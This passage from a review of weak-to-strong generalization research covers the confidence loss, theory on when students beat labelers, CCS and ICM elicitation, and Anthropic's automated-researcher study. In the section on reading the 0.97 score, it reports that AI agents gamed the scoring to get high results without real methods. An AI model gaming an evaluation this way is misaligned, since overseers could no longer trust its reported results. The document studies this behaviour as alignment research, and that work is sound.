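Two remedies helped on particular tasks. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each of which labeled new puzzles for the next larger one. They called this bootstrapping, but it differs from the bootstrapped targets that mix a label with a model's own guess. It improved the larger students' chess, made little difference on the language tasks, and did not help with reward modeling. For reward modeling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones the raters preferred. This raised PGR by 10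 to 20 points.

### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. Let α be the weight on the student's own view, and let its "hard guess" be 1 for yes or 0 for no. The loss is

(1 − α) × (cross-entropy against the weak label) + α × (cross-entropy against the student's hard guess).

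The two terms add up to an ordinary cross-entropy loss with a single mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hard guess.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so its hard guess is 1, and the labeler is certain the answer is "no", so the label is 0. The target depends on α:

| α | Target for "yes" | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0 | Training pulls it all the way to "no" |
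| 0.5 | 0.5 | Training pulls it to complete uncertainty |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Training makes it less sure, but it still contradicts the label |

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. Until then, a fully confident label outweighs the student's own guess, which gives the student a short period to learn what the task is. After that, the student's guess outweighs any label, so it trains mostly on its own guesses.

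The cutoff between a hard guess of yes and one of no also changes with each batch of training examples. The half of the batch with the highest probabilities counts as yes and the rest as no, so a probability of 0.9 counts as no if more than half the batch scored higher. This assumes that half the correct answers are yes, which was true of these datasets because the researchers had balanced them. The adjustment made little difference for most datasets but helped significantly for a few.

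With the weakest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. The researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, which can inflate results, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it didn't help much when the labeler and student were close in size.

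Unlike an asymmetric reward, the confidence loss doesn't require an auditor to identify wrong labels, but it also doesn't distinguish justified contradictions from mistaken ones. If the label is a correct "yes" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, its hard guess is 0 and the target is 0.25, so the student stays wrong. The method works when the student's confident guesses are more accurate than the labels, as GPT-4's usually were on these tasks.

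The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to label data for Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The student beat the labeler on all 21 datasets where the models had room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain could have been chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little effect with models of about these sizes. EleutherAI tried several other changes, including other losses and a second round of training on the student's own labels, but none helped consistently.

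Training a student to trust its own answers can also make it learn less of what its labeler can teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a style of answering. GPT-4o-mini's loss couldn't be changed, so the paper approximated the confidence loss by pairing each question with both the weak model's answer and GPT-4o-mini's own. The student became more accurate but picked up less of the style.

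Another approach uses the labeler's confidence instead of the student's. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the labels their weak models gave with the highest confidence. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model to predict, from the labeler's internal activations, whether each label is correct. It drops the labels that this model rates as unreliable, and reports nearly lossless results.

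### How much the students copied

With unlimited data, a student flexible enough to fit the labels would copy its labeler perfectly, including its mistakes. The results therefore depended on stopping training before this happened.

In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy during training often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student hadn't yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorizing individual labels. It was probably learning to copy the pattern in the labeler's mistakes.

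On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers wouldn't have in the situation the experiment simulates. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered only about a third of the improvement. With the confidence loss, the stopping point mattered less. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the advantage of using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop fell from 15 points to about 5.

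Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with the labeler, and did so separately for questions the labeler got right and wrong. The reason for separating them is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the labeler is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Agrees where labeler is right | Agrees where labeler is wrong | Total agreement | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
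| Perfect copy | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 70% |
| Partial copy | 66 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 84% | 78% |
| Mostly independent | 66 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 75% | 87% |

The last two students are equally good where the labeler is right. All of the difference in accuracy comes from the labeler's mistakes.

In the real experiment, ordinary students agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right, so they had copied some errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the questions the labeler got wrong. In a few of the cases where this loss worked best, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labeler's, as in the last row.

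Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller ones did. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern, including a pattern of mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. In EleutherAI's description, as in the Pomeranian example, the labels are better evidence for the labeler's flawed rule than for the truth, but the student gives the truth a much higher prior probability.

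Another test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activations. Probes trained with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original large model, 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, and 82% after it was fine-tuned on correct labels instead. The probe on the weakly trained student was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model didn't always give it.

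### Errors that a student can predict

If large student models beat their labelers because they find the labelers' errors hard to copy, then making the errors easier to copy should remove the advantage. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same.

In one set of tests, the student was a simple classifier that used all the features a language model had extracted from science questions, while the labeler used only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce everything the labeler did. It improved little on the labeler's accuracy and copied many of its mistakes. The researchers then replaced the labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the labeler's accuracy. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

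They also combined the two kinds of error by taking a labeler the student could reproduce and adding random flips to its labels. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy was close to that of the labeler before the flips.

Other tests used full fine-tuning on the language datasets. The researchers flipped the labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions the ceiling model was least sure of, or the ones it was most confidently right about. The results varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate. The student learned errors that followed an easy rule, such as question length, much faster than it learned a weak model's mistakes. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

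In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak labeler's verdict to every prompt, in a form such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" GPT-4 knew as much about the subject as before, but it could now match the labels by repeating the opinion in the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average PGR was too variable to distinguish from zero.

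### Why a student can beat its labeler

Theorists have proved, under several sets of assumptions, that a student can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. In each case, the student has some constraint or prior knowledge that either makes the labeler's mistakes harder to learn than the truth or supplies information the labeler lacks.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a student that tends to give similar examples the same answer. Suppose a labeler marks film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It will wrongly mark "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive and correctly mark "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that treats the two as paraphrases can't copy the wrong label without contradicting the right one.

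Their condition, called expansion, measures how closely the mislabeled examples are connected to correctly labeled ones. If expansion is 0.8 for a set of negative reviews, a student that always gives paraphrases the same answer will be right on the mislabeled reviews at least 0.8 times as often as on the correctly labeled ones.

Suppose the student copies 10 of the 20 wrong labels. Because it is then right on only half of the mislabeled reviews, it can be right on at most 50 of the other 80 (62.5%). At that maximum, it contradicts 40 labels, 10 wrong and 30 correct, while a student that is always right contradicts only 20. The student that fits the labels best contradicts 16 of the wrong labels and no correct ones, and copies the other 4 wrong labels. Its error rate is 4%, compared with the labeler's 20%.

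The proof assumes that the labeler is right more than half the time in each class, that the student gives consistent answers to most groups of similar examples, and that the mislabeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors. The labeler that calls most Pomeranians cats meets the first condition, because it mislabels only 16% of dogs overall. But photographs of Pomeranians mostly resemble each other, so the mislabeled ones have too few correctly labeled neighbors to meet the last condition. A student can therefore call all Pomeranians cats without making a mistake on any other breed.

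Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule. On negative reviews, where they measured an expansion of 0.85, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews, where expansion was only 0.50, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Their formula had predicted an improvement for the negative reviews and none for the positive ones.

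*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) measures how much a student improves on its weak labeler by the student's "misfit", the error relative to the weak labels that remains after the student has fitted them as well as it can. Suppose a labeler estimates a property of one molecule from two drawings and gives 4 and 8, but the true value is 5. A student that recognizes both drawings as the same molecule has to give one number for both, and the closest fit is 6.

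The labeler's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student's misfit is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and its squared error against the truth is 1. The student therefore improves on the labeler by 5 − 1 = 4, which equals the misfit. If the labeler had instead given 7 both times, the misfit and the improvement would both have been zero.

In general, the theorem says that the improvement is at least as large as the misfit. It assumes that:

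- the error measure is squared error, so the labels are numbers and not classes;
- the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that an average of any two of them is also in the set, as when only the last linear layer of a network is trained;
- the true function is in that set;
- the student finds the best fit to the labels.

A second version lets the last two hold only approximately, but gives a looser bound. Most of OpenAI's tasks were classification, which Charikar and colleagues say their results don't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the approach beyond squared error in 2025.

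In experiments on predicting properties of molecules, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit. But disagreement with the labels is a good sign only if the student has the better representation of the problem. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models in a simulation, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) identify three other ways for a student to improve on its labeler and prove that each works in simple models with normally distributed inputs and very large numbers of examples and parameters.

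The simplest way for a student to outperform its labeler is to correct for noise that the labeler fitted in its own training data. Here both models are linear and use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that a model is less likely to fit noise. If the labeler's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of the noise. If the labeler's penalty was ideal or too large, the student can never outperform it. Even if the labeler's penalty was too small, a student with more parameters than training examples has to choose its penalty from a limited range, and sometimes no penalty in that range works.

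A student can outperform even an ideally tuned labeler if it has better prior information about the solution. In this version, pretraining gives the student a direction that resembles the true solution, and the student's penalty is lighter along that direction. The student outperforms the labeler only if this direction is close enough to the true solution.

The last mechanism applies to tasks with an easy part and a hard part. Moniri and Hassani give the example of conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes both vocabulary and logical reasoning. The labeler learns the vocabulary but not the reasoning. The student already has the reasoning from pretraining, so it ends up with both once it learns the vocabulary from the labeler. The proof covers small neural networks trained for a single step on the labels. The researchers warn that too much training on those labels could make the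 student forget the hard part.

This last mechanism seems closest to what happened with GPT-4, which had much more knowledge than its labelers and got worse when trained on their labels for too long. Correcting for noise probably explains less of the result, because stronger weight penalties didn't significantly help OpenAI's student models. Stopping training early did help, though, and it has an effect similar to that of a weight penalty.

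Later work supports the importance of pretraining. In the simulations reported in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), students that started far from the truth never beat their labelers, while those that started close to it quickly did. These students then stopped improving at a level set by the labeler's errors, and slowly got worse if training continued. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that most theories give the student some initial advantage, such as more capacity, a better penalty or early stopping. It studies students with none of these and finds that the number of examples the labeler provides matters by itself.

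### Whether the result carries over to human labelers

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic about people supervising much stronger models.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes pretraining leakage as one way its experiments differ from supervising future models that know more than people do. GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions much like the ones in the tests, along with their answers. The weak labels may only have had to show it which familiar task to do. A future model wouldn't have learned things no person understands by reading the answers, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

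To test this, the researchers used image models called DINO, which had learned from photographs without labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplied the weak labels. It was right on 56.6% of the test photographs.

| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger DINO model | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although neither was pretrained on class labels. Leakage therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for images. The larger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher.

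The other concern, imitation saliency, is more directly relevant to wrong labels. GPT-4 had no particular reason to be good at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. But it was trained on an enormous amount of text by people, and a future model trained in the same way will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. If people then label its training data, it may learn to answer as they would, a failure that earlier theoretical work calls the human simulator. The test that put the label in the prompt suggests how bad this could be, since it removed nearly all of the improvement. That test was an extreme case, because human errors are harder to predict than a label in the prompt, but they are probably easier to predict than a small language model's mistakes.

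Readers of the paper raised related doubts on the Alignment Forum, in replies to a post titled *Weak to strong generalization*. One questioned the comparison with human supervision, arguing that people who couldn't understand what a model was doing would know their labels were close to random and would stop giving them. This reader thought they would do better to tell the model in plain language what they wanted. The objection is fair when labelers know their labels are worthless, but it has less force when they are confident and wrong, because then they don't know to stop.

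Another reader proposed that the student make two predictions for each question, one of the label and one of the truth. A model that kept the two predictions separate could learn its labeler's habits without adopting them. It might learn, for example, that flattery raises an answer's rating without making the answer better. But developers can check only the first prediction against the labels, and EleutherAI concluded from its own experiments that they need something better than ordinary human labels to find out whether a model generalizes as they hope.

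A third reply suggested that students' answers may become less accurate before they improve. While a student relies on its own prior knowledge to correct the labeler's systematic mistakes, learning to predict the labeler better will make its answers less accurate. It might recover once it understands the labeler well enough to tell when the labeler would want to be overruled.

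## Anthropic's automated search for better weak-to-strong methods

OpenAI's confidence loss gives the student's guess the same weight against every label, whether the labeler is usually right or usually wrong on that kind of question. A better method would estimate how far to trust each label. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents had found several methods that try to do this. The agents, nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their results with one another.

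### The task and the human baseline

The labeler was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with four billion parameters and no fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was much more capable than the labeler, the labeler did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

They set up three tasks that involved choosing between two answers. Each task had two held-out tests, one with questions like those in training and one with different or harder questions.

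| Task | Training and similar test questions | Different or harder test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math: is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

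The agents developed their methods on the chat task, where the "correct" answer is the preference in the dataset, which can be wrong. The researchers used math and code only to check whether the methods worked on other tasks.

The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send a student's predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR.

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

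- ordinary training on the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the labeler was confident about;
- a method that starts from the student's own untrained answers and uses no labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help the labeler.

Their best PGR on the held-out chat questions was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. If the labeler were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, those scores would mean accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

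The human researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and combine them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison". The gap between their results shows that the standard methods left a lot of room for improvement, but it is weaker evidence about what people could have found with the same freedom and number of experiments.

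The agents' starting points also mattered. Each of the nine got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools. Another nine agents without such directions soon converged on a few ideas, mostly forms of training the student on its own answers. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), those agents reached almost three times the human score, well short of the first group's 0.97.

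### What the methods do with a suspect label

Wen and colleagues outlined five of the agents' methods, but not the one that scored 0.97. The five differ in how they treat a suspect label.

| Method | PGR | Treatment of a suspect label |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Mostly leaves it out, then adjusts the student without labels |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Replaces it with a probability for each answer |
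| Overlap density | 0.75 | Drops it |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Brings it in late, after two passes through the half of the data the labeler was most confident about |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Moves it toward 50:50 |

### The EM posterior method

The EM posterior method accounts most explicitly for why a label might be wrong. EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard procedure for problems with missing data. Here the correct answers are missing, and the procedure alternates between estimating them and using the estimates to improve the model.

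The method first estimates the strong model's (the student's) prior, before any training on the labels. It shows the model a question with two replies, A and B, and records how much more probable the model makes the answer "A" than the answer "B". It repeats this with several wordings of the prompt and with the replies in both orders, so three wordings give six measurements. It combines these into a prior probability that A is the better reply, and their spread shows how stable that estimate is.

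**The labeler's error rates.** The method then estimates how likely the labeler is to pick A when A is right and when B is right. This is the noisy-channel model again, except that the rates vary with the labeler's confidence, the strong model's average prediction, how stable that prediction is, and whether the two models agree.

Since the correct answers are missing, the method chooses the rates that make the labeler's choices most probable, given the strong model's priors. Suppose the strong model is certain that the answer is A on 50 questions and B on another 50, and the labeler picks A on 35 of the first group and 20 of the second. The best-fitting rates are 0.7 and 0.4. When the strong model is unsure, each question counts partly toward both rates.

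**Bayes' rule.** Suppose that on a new question the prior for A is 0.2, the rates are again 0.7 and 0.4, and the labeler picks A. That could have happened in two ways:

- A is right and the labeler picked it: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- B is right and the labeler picked A anyway: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

The posterior probability of A is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.32) = 0.30. The label raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.3, but B is still more likely. The student trains on a target of 30% for A and 70% for B, so it learns to contradict the label.

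**Retraining.** The method sharpens the confident posteriors, softens the uncertain ones, and trains the student on the result. The trained student should be a better judge than the untrained model, so the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the labeler's error rates and recalculate the posteriors. It runs this cycle twice. The finished student answers questions without the error model.

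The difference from OpenAI's confidence loss is clearest when the labeler's reliability changes. In each row below, the strong model gives A a probability of 0.2 and the labeler picks A with full confidence. The last column uses 0.75, the highest weight that OpenAI gave the student's own guess.

| Chance the labeler picks A if A is right | Chance it picks A if B is right | EM target for A, before sharpening or softening | Confidence-loss target for A |
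|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The EM method ignores the label when the labeler only guesses, but follows a good labeler's label even when the strong model predicts a different one.

The EM method also resembles the Alignment Forum reader's proposal to make separate predictions, since its error model predicts the label and its student predicts the correct answer. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a similar method, which also combines a model of the correct answer with a model of how the labeler errs on the particular example. But it applies these models only to labels it has already flagged, and replaces each with the single most probable answer. In the example above, it would change the label from A to B outright.

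The separation depends on the quality of the strong model's prior, because the method measures the labeler's errors against that prior. Suppose the strong model wrongly favors longer replies, and the labeler often picks a better short one. The method may then count the correct labels as errors and train the student to contradict them. Where the labels add no useful information, the posterior repeats the prior, including its mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns of this second case, in which a strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. It reports that variance in the strong model can give an early warning. The EM method uses a similar signal when it checks how much the strong model's predictions change with the wording of the prompt.

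### Leaving suspect labels out

The method that scored 0.93 compares each weak label with a prediction derived from the strong model's activations. The prediction comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones. CCS can sort the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so the method chooses the true/false assignment that agrees with most of the weak labels.

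If the label and the CCS probe agree on an example, the method gives the example a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. For example, if the confidences are 0.9 and 0.7 and the small number is 0.1, the weight is 0.9 for agreement and 0.07 for disagreement. Unlike the EM method, this one doesn't try to work out which is right. The student trains briefly on a sample drawn according to these weights.

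The next stage uses no labels. The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves toward the changes that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the two replies. For example, a student does well if it gives reply A a 90% chance of being better in either position, but badly if it gives 90% to whichever reply comes first. The method trains 16 students this way from different random starts and averages their answers, leaving out the most extreme.

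A consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, a student that always prefers the longer reply gives the same answer in both orders and can be as confident as any other student. The last stage therefore depends on the earlier stages to bring the student close to the correct rule.

The overlap-density method keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representations of the questions. A label scores well if a simple classifier can predict it from the representation and similar examples have the same label. The method also favors examples that have many close neighbors and on which the labeler was moderately confident, at about 89% rather than 99% or 55%. It then trains the student on the remaining labels without changing them.

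This should remove isolated mistakes, but it could make systematic ones worse. The nearest neighbors of a Pomeranian photograph are mostly other Pomeranians, so if the labeler calls 80% of Pomeranians cats, a wrong "cat" label matches about 80% of its neighbors and a correct "dog" label matches about 20%. A filter that favors agreement among neighbors would tend to keep the wrong labels and throw out the right ones. The epiplexity method has a similar weakness. It treats an example as more reliable if the student's loss on it falls a lot during training, but a student can learn a predictable mistake as readily as a correct rule.

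### How to read the 0.97

The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring, sometimes getting high scores without using the weak labels or the student's own knowledge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task. PGR depends only on how many of the student's final answers are correct, so a high score alone can't show that a method has learned to separate good labels from bad ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the study as an example of agents optimizing a measure of alignment. It argues that people still have to judge whether such work improves the underlying property or only the measure.

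Even honest entries can have inflated scores. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning that the agents used it to choose among methods. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up that applied similar agents to ten alignment failures, makes this point about its own best-of-150 result. If 100 methods were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the top score would be about 0.10 too high on average. An error of that size would matter for ranking the agents' methods, but it is far too small to explain the jump from 0.23 to 0.97.

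### Transfer to math, code and Claude Sonnet 4

No independent group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026, so the main evidence on whether the methods work elsewhere comes from the researchers' own tests. They applied two of the agents' best ideas from the chat task to math and code. Under their rules, they could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove any part of a method.

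| | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea from the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second idea | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best idea did well on both math and code, and its 0.47 on code was still about twice the human baseline's score. This is better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents hadn't chosen the method for its scores on these tasks. The second idea relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate on code than on math. A method that overrules labels based on those answers will do harm where the answers are less accurate than the labels.

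The researchers also tried the EM method at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical account identifies the method in this trial as EM, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary, however, calls the tested method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed.

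Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the prior. They report that the base model's preferences between replies on the production data were "too weak to drive meaningful label correction". The earlier example shows why weak preferences would stop the method from working. With that example's rates of 0.7 and 0.4, the method contradicts an "A" label only if the prior for A is below about 0.36. A nearly indifferent base model might give A a prior of 0.48, which makes the posterior 0.62, so the student trains on a softened version of the original label.

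A weak prior also makes the labeler's error rates impossible to estimate, as in the Pomeranian example. Suppose the base model gives A a prior of 0.5 on every question, and the labeler picks A 55% of the time. The labeler might pick A 70% of the time when A is right and 40% of the time when A is wrong, which averages to 55%. The labels would fit equally well if those rates were swapped, or if both were 55%. The student should follow the labels in the first case, reverse them in the second and ignore them in the third.

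The researchers suspect they got this result because they failed to draw out what the base model knew, rather than because the method can't work at this scale. They had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and hadn't tried letting it reason first or scoring each reply by the probability the model assigned to its text. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them. For future searches, Anthropic suggests letting agents test their methods on several tasks and datasets from the start.

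## Scoring answers by coherence and mutual prediction instead of labels

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 may have failed because the researchers drew out too little of what the base model knew. Several methods try to draw out that knowledge without labels, so there are no wrong labels to copy. They reward a property that true answers should have. Coherence methods reward answers that fit together, since a statement and its negation, for example, can't both be true. Mutual-prediction methods reward an answer for how much it helps predict other respondents' answers.

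### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which the 0.93 method from Anthropic's automated search later used to check labels. The researchers gave a language model a question such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes", then the same question followed by "No", and recorded the model's activations each time. They subtracted the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example, and did the same for "No", so that the last word alone wouldn't separate the two groups.

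A simple probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Let *p* be the probability for the "Yes" version and *q* the probability for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for everything.

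| Probe's verdict | *p* | *q* | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Probably no | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so CCS can't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, which requires knowing some of the correct answers.

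CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 80%, so it could still find the right answer in the activations on many questions where the output was wrong.

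Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can have a loss of exactly zero without detecting truth. Any rule that sorts questions into two groups gives such a probe. For example, if the rule is whether a question has an even number of letters, the probe gives *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 for the even questions and the reverse for the odd ones.

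The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training produces them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and attributed a randomly chosen opinion to her. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

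Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They expect more sophisticated methods to have a related problem. A language model represents what people believe as well as what is true, and a person's beliefs can also be consistent.

### Internal coherence maximization

A later method looks for a coherent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples itself, and the researchers then fine-tune it on those labels. The search tries to maximize

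α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and records the logarithm of the probability it gives the hidden label. The sum of these logarithms is highest when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognizes.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements:

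1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Labels for 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the rest | Mutual predictability |
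|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0 | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 0.3 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | 2 | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 0.6 | −2.04 |

The method needs the penalty for contradictions because, as the third row shows, labels that are all "true" are easy to predict from one another. The last row reverses every correct label. It is as consistent as the first row and scores lower only because the pretrained model associates "harmless" with honesty. ICM can therefore choose between an answer and its opposite, which CCS cannot do, but it relies entirely on the model's prior to make that choice.

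Trying every combination of labels would take too long. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It repairs any contradictions this causes and keeps the change if the score rises. To recover from early mistakes, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does so less often as the search goes on. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

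Wen and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning on supplied labels. The tasks were to judge solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

| Task | Supplied labels | Accuracy with supplied labels (%) | ICM (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
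| TruthfulQA | Correct answers | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | One rater's choice per pair | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

On Alpaca, the test answers were the majority choices of four raters. A model trained on its own labels predicted that majority better than one trained on individual raters' choices. On another task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time and ICM was right about 80% of the time.

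ICM's label errors did less harm than random errors. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match ICM's accuracy. A model that saw these labels in its prompt did substantially worse than one that saw ICM's. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, random errors had been the easiest kind to overcome. ICM's errors may be less harmful because they are mostly ones the model would have made anyway, so the model learns nothing new from them, whereas random flips make the task itself harder to recognize.

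Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. A third reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison depends on that model's scores, which may contain errors.

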